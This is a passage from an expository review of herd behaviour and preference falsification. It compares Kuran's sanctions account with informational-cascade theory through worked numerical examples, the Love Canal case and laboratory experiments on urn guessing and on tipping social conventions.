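Under sustained pressure, Galindo-Silva writes, there is eventually "little left to falsify". In the club, suppose half of the opponents' successors grow up accepting the rule, so that 65 members now like it and 35 do not. The show of hands is still unanimous, but the rule would now survive a secret ballot. Even if all 35 opponents openly voted against it, each would lose 6.5 units of goodwill and gain only 4 units from being honest, so they would soon go back to voting for it.

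The two generations also respond differently to the same small shock, much like Kuran's discontented and divided countries. Suppose the penalty that each vote for the rule imposes on anyone who votes against it drops from 0.041 to 0.040 units, just enough that an opponent would vote honestly even if they expected to be the only one. In the first generation, 70 people then vote against the rule and it falls, while in the second, 35 do and it survives.

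Sincere support does not always make a convention safer. In a further simulation, Centola and colleagues let opponents who kept enforcing the norm gradually come to believe in it. By step 80, everyone except the original believers was enforcing it. Around step 560 enforcement collapsed, and by step 600 two thirds of the population refused to comply. The converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, and their new convictions were too weak to make them pressure others, so the remaining opponents were free to deviate.

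The club's new supporters penalise dissent every time they vote, whereas the simulated converts stop penalising it. Conversion therefore protects a convention if the converts keep penalising dissent or if hardly anyone remains unconverted. If many people still comply only out of fear, conversion can remove the enforcers the convention depends on.

Sincere support may also rest on ignorance. People who accept a convention because they have never heard the case against it resemble a herd, because their agreement depends on others keeping information to themselves. New arguments could change their minds, even though a few more dissenters or slightly lighter penalties would not. But persuading people usually takes longer than bringing out dissent they already feel. In India, public criticism of caste became widespread in the nineteenth century, but the system of reserved jobs and university places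 for disadvantaged castes took shape only in the second half of the twentieth, and most Indians still marry within their caste.

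## Which small shocks overturn which kind of agreement

Whether an agreement survives a small shock depends on how close its members already are to acting differently. The herd view and Kuran's view differ on how often people in each kind of agreement are that close and on whether anyone could tell.

### The borderline argument

In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that small shocks can overturn a pattern upheld by sanctions, gains from matching others or a taste for conformity only if people "happen to be very close to the borderline" between two choices. By contrast, a society whose members copy one another "will systematically tend to land close to the borderline", because a cascade forms on little evidence.

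In the village, a farmer whose own trial went badly still gives the new seed a 57 per cent chance of being better. That is seven points from indifference, and the gap doesn't widen as more farmers adopt the seed. In the penalty example, by contrast, each person who conforms makes deviating less attractive to the others. Deviating brings a private gain of 1 and a penalty of 4 times the share who conform, so a lone deviant loses 3 when everyone else conforms.

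This argument is about where groups settle, and it allows for fragile conventions. So does the footnote's concession that Kuran's model can be sensitive to small shifts for specific parameter values. The footnote describes the model accurately, since Kuran takes private preferences and the rewards for loyalty as given and changes them by hand from one graph to the next. But it doesn't explain how they change in a real society.

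Kuran could reply that a society can move towards the borderline without any visible sign. In the discontented country described earlier, the tipping point fell from 33 to 2 per cent before anyone dissented, so its government had no reason to offer concessions or raise penalties. In his 1991 article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, Kuran argued that people who suppressed their antipathy misled everyone, including themselves, and gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility".

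The reply answers only part of the argument. A cascade approaches the borderline because of how its members learn, but nothing in Kuran's model pushes a society that way. Private opinion could drift towards the government just as quietly as away from it. Kuran shows that a sanctioned order can reach the borderline unnoticed, not that such orders tend to. An order might spend 50 years far from its tipping point and one year close to it. Nearly all orders picked at random would then be robust, even if nearly all those studied in the last months before a revolution were fragile.

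### Four shocks, three examples

Comparing the theories shock by shock shows more exactly where they disagree. The example of a herd is the village where trials are right 70 per cent of the time, and the example of a sanctioned convention is the penalty example. For Kuran's view, the examples are the two societies of ten people before anyone had a bad experience at the ministry, each with one open dissident. In the "unbroken" society, the thresholds begin 0, 20, 20, 30 and keep rising without a gap. In the "gapped" society, they begin 0, 20, 30, 30, so nobody is ready to join when the opposition reaches 20 per cent.

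Kuran's lists give people's thresholds but not their gains or losses. To apply the same shocks everywhere, suppose that open dissenters in these societies face the same penalty as deviants in the penalty example, 4 units times the share who stay loyal. A person with a threshold of 20 per cent must then gain 3.2 units from being honest, because that is the penalty when 80 per cent are loyal. A person with a threshold of 80 per cent gains only 0.8 units. In the penalty example, everyone gains 1 unit.

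| Shock | Village herd | Penalty example | Unbroken society | Gapped society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak public news about merit | Breaks | Holds | No visible change | No visible change |
| One visible deviant | Depends on how others explain the deviance | Holds | Dissent grows to 90% | Dissent settles at 20% |
| Disclosure of what people privately want | Holds | Holds unless people then expect more than 75% to deviate | Dissent grows to 90% if people expect 20% | Dissent grows to 90% if people expect 30% |
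| Penalty cut from 4 to 3 | No effect | Holds | Dissent grows to 90% | Dissent grows to 90% |

A report that is right 57 per cent of the time breaks the herd, because farmers with bad trials start to reject the seed. In the penalty example, if bad news about the convention raises everyone's gain from deviating by 0.2, a lone deviant still loses 2.8, so nobody deviates. In the ten-person societies, the same rise lowers every threshold by five percentage points. The person closest to joining now has a threshold of 15 per cent, but the opposition is still at 10 per cent, so nobody else joins.

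A second piece of news of the same size brings that threshold down to 10 per cent, and dissent then spreads to all ten people in both societies. In the penalty example, a lone deviant would still lose 2.6. Judging by the effect of the first report, an observer would expect the second to be harmless. The gap doesn't stop dissent from spreading this time because the news lowers everyone's threshold at once, whereas the bad day at the ministry lowered only one person's.

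The effect of a single deviant on a herd depends on what later people infer from the deviation. Bikhchandani and colleagues reasoned that nobody in a cascade has a motive to deviate to influence later people, since later choices don't affect the deviant's payoff. They therefore assumed that later people treat a deviant as if the deviant had made the expected choice. On that assumption, a lone deviant has no effect on the herd. But if a farmer rejects a popular seed, the neighbours might well conclude that the farmer's trial went badly. Their estimate of the probability that the seed is better would then fall from 75 to 57 per cent, and the next farmer with a bad trial would put it at 36 per cent and reject the seed.

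In a group of 100, one deviant lowers the penalty from 4 to 3.96. One person is a tenth of a ten-person society, so a fairer comparison is ten of the 100 deviating together, but that lowers the penalty only to 3.6. In the ten-person societies, one extra dissenter has the same effect as the bad day at the ministry, even if that dissenter conforms again the next day. The unbroken society tips, and the gapped one gains a single lasting dissident.

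Disclosing what people privately want has no effect on the herd. If the village held a secret ballot, every farmer would vote for the new seed, including those whose trials went badly. The farmers know one another's preferences but not one another's trial results, so disclosing the results could change their minds. If ten followers published their results, and seven trials had gone badly and three well, the probability that the new seed is better would fall from 75 to 9 per cent.

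Disclosure would be more dramatic in the other examples, but the size of the majority for change is a poor guide to the effect of disclosure. In the penalty example, everyone would vote to abolish the convention. In each ten-person society the vote would be nine to one, since the tenth person gains nothing from dissent. Yet the unanimous group would keep its convention unless people expected more than 75 per cent of it to deviate together, while the ten-person societies would need an expectation of only 20 or 30 per cent. A ballot doesn't measure how strongly people object, and the first people to speak out have to be those who object strongly.

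The penalty cut produces the sharpest difference between the two versions of the sanctions theory. In the penalty example, a lone deviant now loses 2 instead of 3, and the convention survives. In the ten-person societies, a person's gain of 3.2 from honesty now exceeds the highest possible penalty, so that person speaks out whatever others do. A person who gains 2.8 needs to see only 7 per cent dissenting, down from 30. Dissent grows to 90 per cent in both societies. A cut to just under 3.5 would have been enough, whereas the convention in the penalty example survives until the penalty falls below 1.

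The order falls because its members differ in how much they gain from honesty, and the most discontented gain enough to speak out first. Greater discontent does not explain why this order falls while the penalty example holds. The average gain from honesty in the unbroken society is 2.12. If all ten people gained exactly that much, a lone dissenter would still lose 0.88 after the cut, so nobody would speak out. The penalty example is robust partly because it leaves out differences between members.

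The shocks have no common unit, so we can't say whether a report that is right 57 per cent of the time is smaller than a one-quarter cut in the penalty. The table does support a narrower conclusion, that news about merit overturns the herd but mostly leaves the sanctioned orders in place, while a change in penalties can overturn a sanctioned order but doesn't affect the herd.

### When information and reputation reinforce each other

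Many real agreements combine copying with fear of disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, studied public alarms that involve both. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. As more people voice alarm, others hear more examples and find the danger more believable. Sceptics also risk more harm to their reputations, so they fall silent or join in, and the examples multiply. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

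Kuran thus accepted much of the herd view. Citing Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, he and Sunstein write that a judgement spread by a purely informational cascade can be fragile because it rests on little information. They disagree with the herd view about how common such cascades are, since they consider them the exception.

Their longest example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State that a chemical company filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A neighbourhood later grew up around it. In 1978, after newspapers reported leaking chemicals, a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Findings of high rates of miscarriage and other illness, and of damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, then spread the alarm. Other scientists later discredited both sets of findings.

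There was contrary evidence. In 1980 a panel set up by the state's governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency studied 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported no evidence of contamination. By then the authorities had ordered the relocation of more than 900 families, and Congress had passed a law providing $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems, above water pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer.

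If the alarm had been a pure herd, much weaker evidence should have ended it. Kuran and Sunstein attribute its persistence to the treatment of doubters. People who questioned the alarming data risked fierce criticism and accusations of joining a cover-up, so residents with reservations met fewer and fewer others who shared them, and eventually began to wonder what they had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the case can't establish it, because residents who distrusted the company and the government would have discounted reassuring studies even without pressure from neighbours. The 1987 ranking also concerned waste sites in general, and one safe site is weak evidence that the others are safe.

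Concern for reputation could make the village's herd harder to break. Suppose a farmer gains 1 unit from planting the better seed and, once the herd has formed, loses r units of goodwill by rejecting the popular seed. The farmer then rejects the popular seed only if the probability that it is better is below (1 − r)/2. If r is 0, a report has to be right slightly more than 57 per cent of the time to break the herd. The figure rises to 66 per cent if r is 0.2 and to 75 per cent if r is 0.4. If r is above 1, farmers will keep planting the popular seed even after learning for certain that it is worse.

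Reputation also changes which shock could overturn the agreement next. Suppose r is 0.4 and a report that is right 70 per cent of the time goes against the new seed. A farmer whose own trial went badly now puts the probability that the seed is better at 36 per cent, but plants it anyway because the cut-off is 30 per cent. For farmers like this one, the herd has become a convention. If r then drops to 0.25, the cut-off rises to 37.5 per cent and these farmers reject the seed. Before the report, the same drop would have changed nothing. News with no visible effect can therefore remove the sincere support for an agreement and leave it dependent on penalties.

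Information and concern for reputation can also lead people to say opposite things in public. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a prominent columnist who dismisses the worries about a waste site. One reader believes the site is dangerous because most people seem alarmed, and says so. Another is equally convinced but pretends to be calm because she fears the columnist could damage her career. If enough people are in her position, the public may ignore a grave danger.

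### When social rewards weaken the evidence

When everyone knows that people gain by conforming, their conformity is weaker evidence of what they have learned. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) uses this effect in an appendix to construct a case in which a wish to conform reduces herding.

People choose in turn between two options. Each gains 1 from choosing correctly, plus a bonus proportional to the share of earlier people who made the same choice. In one example, eight people in ten have a strong signal (right about 98 per cent of the time), one has a medium signal (right about 93 per cent of the time), and one has a signal little better than a coin toss. Without the bonus, a second person with a strong or medium signal against the first person's choice will choose the other option. If the second person agrees instead, the third can infer that the second had no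 strong or medium signal against the first choice. The two matching choices then outweigh any signal the third might have, and a herd begins.

With the bonus, a second person conforms even if they have a contrary signal of medium strength, so agreement between the first two people is weaker evidence. A third person with a strong contrary signal now follows that signal. The chance that the third person's choice depends on their own signal rises from about 8 per cent to 100 per cent, even though the first two people agree slightly more often (94 per cent of the time, up from 92).

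The example depends on finely balanced numbers. The first person's choice is right about 93 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as a medium signal. A second person with a contrary medium signal is therefore nearly indifferent, and a bonus of about two millionths of a unit is enough to decide their choice. Heinsalu's other example uses a bonus of 0.04 and stronger signals but gives much the same probabilities. The two examples prove that the effect is possible but give little reason to think it common.

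*Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) examines the same tension when people are rewarded for expressing one particular opinion. It studies public agreement on an account that blames the wrong party, as when French opinion condemned the innocent Alfred Dreyfus and applauded the actual spy. In the model, people choose in turn which of two accounts to endorse. Each person gains 1 for endorsing the true account and an extra reward for endorsing the favoured one, whether or not it is true. If the extra reward is 0.2, a person endorses the other account only when at least 60 per cent sure that it is true.

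The reward makes the favoured account more attractive but also makes each endorsement of it weaker evidence. In the simplest case, where strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence, the first effect is stronger. A larger reward makes a false consensus on the favoured account more likely and any consensus on it less reliable. If nobody's private evidence favours either account by more than four to one, and people start out thinking the accounts equally likely, consensus on the favoured account is right 80 per cent of the time with no reward. That falls to 73 per cent with a reward of 0.2 and 57 per cent with a reward of 0.5.

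Both effects can reverse if private evidence has a less regular pattern. In one example from Gradwohl and colleagues, a somewhat larger reward makes the first endorsement too weak to start a cascade alone. Agreement then forms only after more evidence arrives, and a false consensus becomes less likely. But they also prove that a large enough increase in the reward always restores the usual result.

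In the simplest case, where the reward is fixed, people's shared belief still settles at the point where the strongest contrary signal would just fail to change anyone's endorsement. The reward only moves that point. A slight cut in the reward, or a little contrary news, would therefore lead people with the strongest contrary evidence to speak up again. A fixed reward lacks the protection of a penalty that grows as more people conform.

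### Hidden opinions and abrupt change

Researchers in 2026 used two physics-style models to test whether concealing opinions makes collective opinion change suddenly. In *A Shy Voter Model* (Kim, Park and Kahng, 2026), each person openly holds one of two opinions or stays hidden. At each step, a randomly chosen person looks at eight others. If the visible opinions show a clear majority, the person hides with some probability and otherwise adopts the majority opinion. If the visible opinions are nearly balanced, the person either hides or picks a side at random.

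Kim and colleagues start their model with everyone openly holding the same opinion, then raise the probability that people hide their opinions from a majority. If people who see a balanced group hide 90 per cent of the time, the visible majority survives until the probability of hiding from a majority reaches about 60 per cent, then disappears all at once. If people who see a balanced group hide only 60 per cent of the time, the majority shrinks gradually to nothing. Others can't see hidden opinions, so hiding makes more groups look balanced, which leads more people to hide.

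This model agrees with Kuran's claim that concealment can turn gradual change into sudden change, but it describes silence more than falsification, and the people who stay silent in it have no lasting private opinion to reveal. Its jump also comes with some warning, because the balance of visible opinion swings more and more widely before it, whereas in Kuran's discontented country visible dissent stays at zero until the end.

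Baldassarri, Jacquier and Zocca (2026), in *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences*, keep private opinions in their model. People sit on a grid with four neighbours each. Everyone has a fixed private preference for one side, the other or neither, and publicly takes one of the two sides. The group has a total tension, which rises when people's public sides differ from their neighbours' or from their own preferences. People readily switch sides when doing so lowers the tension, and the more a switch would raise it, the more rarely they make it.

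Suppose everyone publicly supports one side and agreement with neighbours has the lowest weight that the main results allow. An opponent who speaks out raises the tension by 6 units if no neighbours dissent, raises it by 2 if one does, and lowers it by 2 if two do. A lone dissenter will therefore usually give in, but a patch of dissent that happens to grow large enough can keep spreading. The group can stay in one state for an extremely long time and then leave it when such a patch spreads. Baldassarri and colleagues find that people with no private preference can also stabilise the boundary between the two camps and change how hard it is for either to take over.

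The result supports the sanctions view for isolated deviants, and adds that small clusters of deviants threaten a convention more than one would expect from their size. Neither model tests Kuran's main reply to the borderline argument. One has no lasting private preferences and the other holds them fixed, so private opinion can't change in either model while public opinion stays the same.

### When the ranking holds and when it reverses

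The 1992 ranking of herds as fragile and sanctioned conventions as robust is most secure when the shock is news about which choice is better. It also requires a herd whose members would all have followed regardless, and a convention whose penalties grow as more people conform and far exceed what even its most discontented members would gain by breaking it. The village has such a herd, and the tie-wearing office had such a convention under its old manager.

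A small shock that lowers penalties or reveals dissent overturns a convention backed by social sanctions more easily than a herd if people's private gains from deviating are spread out without large gaps and those most willing to deviate are already close to doing so.

A herd can also withstand news about merit better than a convention backed by sanctions, even though herds are supposed to be vulnerable to such news. The village herd became very hard to break once a few farmers were known to act on their own trials and none of them dissented, whereas two mild pieces of bad news are enough to end the old order in the unbroken society.

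## Do herds break easily in experiments?

The theory of informational cascades predicts that one well-informed person or one weak piece of public news can break a herd of any length. Economists can test this in the laboratory because they control what each participant privately knows, which nobody could observe among real farmers or surgeons. Participants do form herds, but long herds are harder to break than short ones, and the people who should break them according to the theory mostly go along.

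### The urn experiment

Most of these experiments follow the design in Anderson and Holt's 1997 paper, *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. It uses six participants and two urns. Urn A holds two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", while urn B holds two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenter picks one urn at random without revealing which. Participants then take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it came from. They know all the earlier guesses but not what anyone else drew. At the end, the experimenter reveals the urn and pays $2 for each correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

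Each ball is a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. As in the farming village, once the first two people have made the same guess, everyone after them should repeat it, whatever they draw.

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, calculated that Anderson and Holt's participants followed the herd 70 per cent of the time when their own ball contradicted it. The figure was 64 per cent after two identical guesses and 80 per cent after five, although the last three guesses should have added no information.

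In another version, Anderson and Holt drew one or two extra balls in front of everyone after the fourth guess, much as the farming magazine published its trial. Two contrary balls, one public and one private, are enough to cancel the two guesses that start a cascade. But cascades collapsed in only five of the 13 cases where participants had several draws against the herd. Thirteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and someone whose evidence is exactly balanced can reasonably guess either way.

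### Why better-informed people join long herds

*Are Longer Cascades More Stable?* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2005) compared data from several laboratories and found that they are. Participants were more willing to follow bigger crowds, even in games where the theory predicted the opposite.

Most participants in such games have no good reason to leave the herd, however, so the fact that they stay is weak evidence about what people with a good reason would do. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues therefore added people who should have left the herd whenever their own ball contradicted it. In each session at the University of Strasbourg, nine students had balls that indicated the right answer two thirds of the time, and their guesses were public. Seven others saw these guesses but had balls that indicated the right answer four fifths of the time, and their own guesses stayed private. A correct guess earned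 10 francs and a wrong one lost 5. One of the two possible answers had a 55 per cent chance of being right from the start, which prevented ties.

When the public guesses formed a herd on the likelier answer, a better-informed student whose ball pointed to the other answer should have put the herd's chance of being right at 38 per cent, however long the herd was. Such students should have broken a herd on 107 occasions, but did so on only about a third of them. They broke at least half of the herds in which one answer led by three guesses or fewer, but only 15 per cent of those with five or more identical guesses.

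In half of the sessions, the experimenters also paid students for accurate estimates of the probabilities. After drawing a single ball that favoured the likelier answer, students put that answer's chance of being right at 66 per cent on average, fairly close to the correct figure of 71. But their confidence in a herd kept rising with its length, roughly as if everyone in it had reported their own ball. A student who reasoned that way, and who had seen five guesses for the likelier answer but drawn a contrary ball, would think the herd 91 per cent likely to be right.

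Conforming didn't hurt the better-informed students, who guessed correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if they had always followed their own balls. The less-informed students had kept to their own balls in about three out of ten cases where the theory told them to follow the herd, so a long run of identical guesses did contain extra information. Peres and colleagues' revealers have the same effect in theory.

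### When joining is a mistake

March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, gave some participants a stronger reason to resist the herd. Seven people made public guesses using balls that pointed to the right answer 14 times in 21. Eight others watched and made private guesses, sometimes with balls that were right 18 times in 21. March and Ziegelmeyer estimated from the guesses that a herd never contained more information than two of the weaker balls. Two weaker balls favour an answer by four to one, while one stronger ball favours it by six to one. Participants with a stronger ball should therefore always have trusted it over the herd.

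The average participant nevertheless followed the majority once it led by at least four guesses. If we ignore the small initial advantage of one answer, a herd that gives odds of four to one for one answer is right only 40 per cent of the time when a participant's own ball gives odds of six to one for the other. These participants would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guesses. In the Strasbourg experiment, the better balls gave odds of four to one, the same as two weaker balls together. Following the crowd there only slightly reduced expected earnings, and increased them if the crowd contained any further information.

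Participants divided almost equally into successful learners, conformists, and dissenters, who relied too much on their own balls. Many participants followed the crowd too readily when they had a strong ball and not readily enough when they had a weak one.

Three further experiments traced the causes by changing what participants saw:

| What participants saw | Conformists | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
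| Other people's balls | 14% | 32% |
| Guesses by computers that followed the theory exactly | 44% | 16% |
| Guesses by other people | 34% | 49% |

Participants who saw the balls directly didn't have to work out what anyone's guess meant. They still went against a strong ball of their own when the incentive to trust it was 1.4 times as strong as the incentive to reject it, so part of the problem was how they combined the evidence. Participants who saw computers' guesses made a second error. They tended to treat each guess as a sign of what the computer had drawn, even though a computer in a cascade ignores its ball. When the guesses came from people, participants doubted that those people had paid enough attention to their own balls. This doubt made participants less likely to follow the crowd against a strong ball of their own, but also too slow to learn from a few guesses when their ball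 was weaker.

The experiments with computers also help to rule out social pressure as the main cause, because nobody would have disapproved of a participant who privately disagreed with a computer. So even without sanctions, a herd can become harder to break as it grows, if its members mistake repetition for evidence.

### Herds that break and form again

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and McKelvey reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They had groups of 20 or 40 people at two Californian universities guess in turn. Each urn held nine balls, five or six of which were the right colour. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

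The table shows how often a cascade formed and nobody had yet guessed against it. In theory, every cell should be at least 98 per cent.

| Experiment | Accuracy of each ball | After 6 people | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Holt, groups of 6 | 67% | 64% | – | – | – |
| Goeree and colleagues, groups of 20 | 67% | 50% | 31% | 13% | – |
| Goeree and colleagues, groups of 40 | 67% | 53% | 42% | 32% | 13% |
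| Goeree and colleagues, groups of 20 | 56% | 36% | 15% | 4% | – |
| Goeree and colleagues, groups of 40 | 56% | 36% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

Only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40 contained a cascade that never broke. A typical sequence contained at least three cascades, one after another. About 84 per cent of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so later participants could learn from their dissent.

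This gave groups a chance to correct their mistakes. When a cascade on the wrong urn broke, the next was on the right urn more than 21 per cent of the time, while a broken correct cascade was followed by a wrong one less than 6 per cent of the time. Groups therefore moved towards the right urn, but slowly, because nearly four fifths of the broken wrong cascades formed again on the same urn. At that rate, a group would need to break a wrong cascade about five times, on average, before switching to the right one.

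### How both findings can be true

Goeree and colleagues counted a cascade as broken as soon as one person guessed against it, whereas the other two teams measured how likely a particular person was to do so. A small chance per person adds up over a long sequence. Suppose a third of the people who join a correct herd draw a contrary ball, and 15 per cent of those act on it. Each newcomer then has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the herd. The herd has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving the next 18 people and a 14 per cent chance of surviving the next 38, even though most people who draw a contrary ball still follow it.

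The two sides also agree about length, since Goeree and colleagues too found that a cascade became less likely to collapse the longer it had lasted. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues put the chance of collapse below 10 per cent after a dozen identical guesses when the drawn balls were right two thirds of the time. Most cascades in the long sequences broke early.

Even when a dissenting guess "broke" a herd, the herd usually resumed. Among people who guessed immediately after a dissenter and whose own ball agreed with the old herd, only 10 per cent followed the dissenter. These herds were easy to interrupt but fairly hard to overturn, so they were not very fragile if fragility means that a small shock can permanently change what a group does.

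The accuracy of private information mattered more than the theory predicts. When balls were right 56 per cent of the time, only five of 172 sequences contained a cascade that never broke, compared with 20 of 150 when balls were right 67 per cent of the time. In one extra session, with balls that were right 75 per cent of the time, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people contained an unbroken cascade. A single session is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern. People with poor information often guess against the crowd because they have little reason to trust the crowd's information either.

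Participants also resisted herding at the start more than they should have. In an earlier experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker, which Ziegelmeyer and colleagues describe, people had to pay a small fee to see a ball. Only the first person should have paid, since everyone else could copy, but many later participants paid too. The theory's prediction that a herd of farmers would stop running trials may therefore be too pessimistic, at least early on. Weizsäcker later combined 13 cascade experiments and found that when people would have done better to go against their own signal, they did so less than half the time.

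Young herds break more often than the theory predicts because people rely heavily on their own information, and old herds break less often because people count every follower as new evidence. In fashion or medicine, many small herds may disappear before anyone notices them, so the ones researchers later study have already survived their most fragile period.

### Adding a reward for agreement

None of these participants gained anything by matching the others. Hung and Plott (2001) changed that in *Information Cascades*, which compared three ways of paying people for the same kind of guess.

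| What earned the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Guessing correctly | Cascades formed, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment |
| A correct majority | Far fewer cascades |
| Mainly matching the majority, with less for being correct | Substantial cascades |

*Herding with and without Payoff Externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2005) compares earlier experiments in which people earned money for their own correct guesses. When the ball they had drawn contradicted a cascade, they followed the cascade 77 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues count an unbroken cascade in 62 per cent of 89 ten-person sequences from Hung and Plott's data.

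Paying everyone for a correct majority gives people a reason to reveal what they know. If nine people each draw a ball that indicates the right answer two thirds of the time, and all report what they drew, the majority will be right 86 per cent of the time. If they herd as the theory predicts, that falls to about 80 per cent. The reward makes each person care about the harm that Banerjee called the herd externality, and Hung and Plott's participants responded by herding less.

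Drehmann and colleagues (2007) tested rewards for matching on a much larger scale. Their 2002 internet experiment attracted more than 6,000 people, more than 2,400 of whom took part in the versions relevant here. Participants chose between two investments in groups of 20. Investment A had a 55 per cent chance of being the successful one, and each person received a private tip that was right 60 per cent of the time. A correct choice earned ten lottery tickets. In some groups, people also earned either 0.4 tickets or one ticket, depending on the group, for every other member who made the same choice.

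A simple measure of herding is the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of identical choices. Twenty people choosing in turn would produce one run if they all chose alike and 20 if each chose differently from the person before.

| Reward for each matching choice | Groups | Average number of runs | Correlation between the majority after two people and the final majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 9.8 | 0.08 |
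| 0.4 tickets | 12 | 8.6 | 0.28 |
| 1 ticket | 6 | 4.5 | 0.86 |

If everyone had followed their own tip, the average would have been about 10.1 runs. Groups without a matching reward were therefore almost as changeable as groups whose members ignored one another. When, according to the theory, these participants should have followed others against their own tip, they did so only 34 per cent of the time, and a separate set of 267 management consultants did so only 16 per cent of the time. Participants who could see everyone's tips and choices still went against their own tip in only 41 per cent of the cases where stronger evidence contradicted it, so distrust of other people's judgement was not the only reason people stuck to their own tips.

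The larger reward halved the number of runs, and the first two choices usually settled which investment the majority would favour. The smaller reward had a much weaker effect. Only six groups received the larger reward, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain, but the direction agrees with Hung and Plott's result and with the sanctions view. When Drehmann and colleagues instead charged people 0.4 tickets for each earlier member who had made the same choice, the average number of runs rose to 10.4, and more than a quarter of the groups split exactly evenly.

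People responded mainly to those who had already chosen. In another version, participants earned tickets only when later members matched them, and the results were close to those with no matching reward. Someone deciding whether to break with a convention may likewise give more weight to how many people conform now than to how many will later.

In these experiments the rewards for agreement came from the experimenter, but Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) let participants evaluate one another. The possibility of punishment made people conform more in factual judgements, artistic preferences and a creative task, while the possibility of reward encouraged them to stand out. Penalties for deviating therefore support agreement more reliably than prizes, which people may try to win by being different.

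### What survives of the 1992 contrast

The 2024 version of Bikhchandani and colleagues' review of cascade theory still lists fragile mass behaviour among the consequences of social learning. The experiments support their premise that herds provide little evidence, since even the long herds that March and Ziegelmeyer studied contained no more information than two private signals. But people did not treat that evidence as weak, so weak news would not necessarily change their minds.

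The difference is large even in Anderson and Holt's simple game. If people reason as the theory assumes, a public report has to be right more than 67 per cent of the time to make someone with a contrary ball leave the herd, however long the herd is. If they count every guess as a separate ball, the report has to be right more than 94 per cent of the time after five identical guesses and more than 99.8 per cent after ten. A single dissenter also has little influence on them, because they see one contrary ball against many. Herds can therefore grow stronger as more people join, a property the 1992 paper had attributed to sanctions, rewards for matching and a taste for conformity.

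The experiments still support a different contrast, because reliable enough information could end agreement in some groups, while even certainty could not end it in others. In Drehmann and colleagues' groups without a matching reward, anyone who learned for certain which investment would succeed would have chosen it. The same was true with the smaller reward, since matching all 19 other members earned 7.6 tickets and being right earned ten. With the larger reward, matching all 19 earned 19 tickets, so a person who knew that the whole group was wrong would still have earned more by agreeing with it.

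## What it takes to overturn a sanctioned convention

Several recent experiments have measured what it takes to overturn a convention when deviating from it is costly. The experimenters pay participants to conform and, once a convention is established, either give them a reason to want a different one or plant dissenters in the group.

### A convention that turns harmful

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the convention in every society. But in each round, each member's payoffs could change permanently to favor green. Eventually everyone preferred green, and all would have gained if the whole society had switched. Participants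 knew how quickly preferences would change, so pluralistic ignorance could not explain why a society kept choosing blue.

Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which grew with the number of members choosing the other colour. The first people to try green therefore lost the most. Suppose the penalty is p times the share choosing the other colour, and b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers. If a share q of the others choose green, a member who chooses green has a 1 − q chance of meeting a blue partner and then pays p(1 − q), which comes to p(1 − q)² on average. A member who chooses blue pays pq² on average. Someone who prefers green does better to choose it if

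b > p(1 − q)² − pq² = p(1 − 2q).

The tipping point is therefore q = ½ − b/(2p), the formula that Andreoni and colleagues used.

In the basic version, the largest possible penalty was about seven times the gain, which put the tipping point at 43 per cent. None of the six societies abandoned blue. In other versions, the experimenters changed the gain or the penalty. Raising the gain lowered the tipping point to 30 per cent, and all six societies switched to green. Cutting the penalty lowered it to 23 per cent, and five of the six societies switched.

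These changes nearly tripled the gain or cut the penalty by about three quarters, but smaller ones might have been enough. The model predicts that societies will switch if the tipping point is below about 35 per cent. In the basic version, the tipping point would have reached that level if the gain had slightly more than doubled or the penalty had fallen by slightly more than half.

The model predicts such a sharp divide because somebody has to go first. In the basic version, the first person to choose green loses about 6b in that round, while a completed switch would earn them an extra b per round. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if it brings the switch forward by at least six rounds. With the higher gain, one and a half rounds would be enough. From participants' choices, Andreoni and colleagues estimated that people expected going first to bring the switch forward by 1.7 rounds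 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. By those estimates, about 1 per cent of people would go first in the basic version, compared with 55 per cent when the gain was higher.

In another version, members set the penalties themselves. They could have lowered the penalties to make the switch easier, but they raised them over time, and only one of six societies changed. People who had just lost a lot by mismatching were especially likely to raise the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues think that members wanted to avoid the losses of a transition. Like private dissenters who punish other dissenters, members paid to protect a convention that they would all have been better off without.

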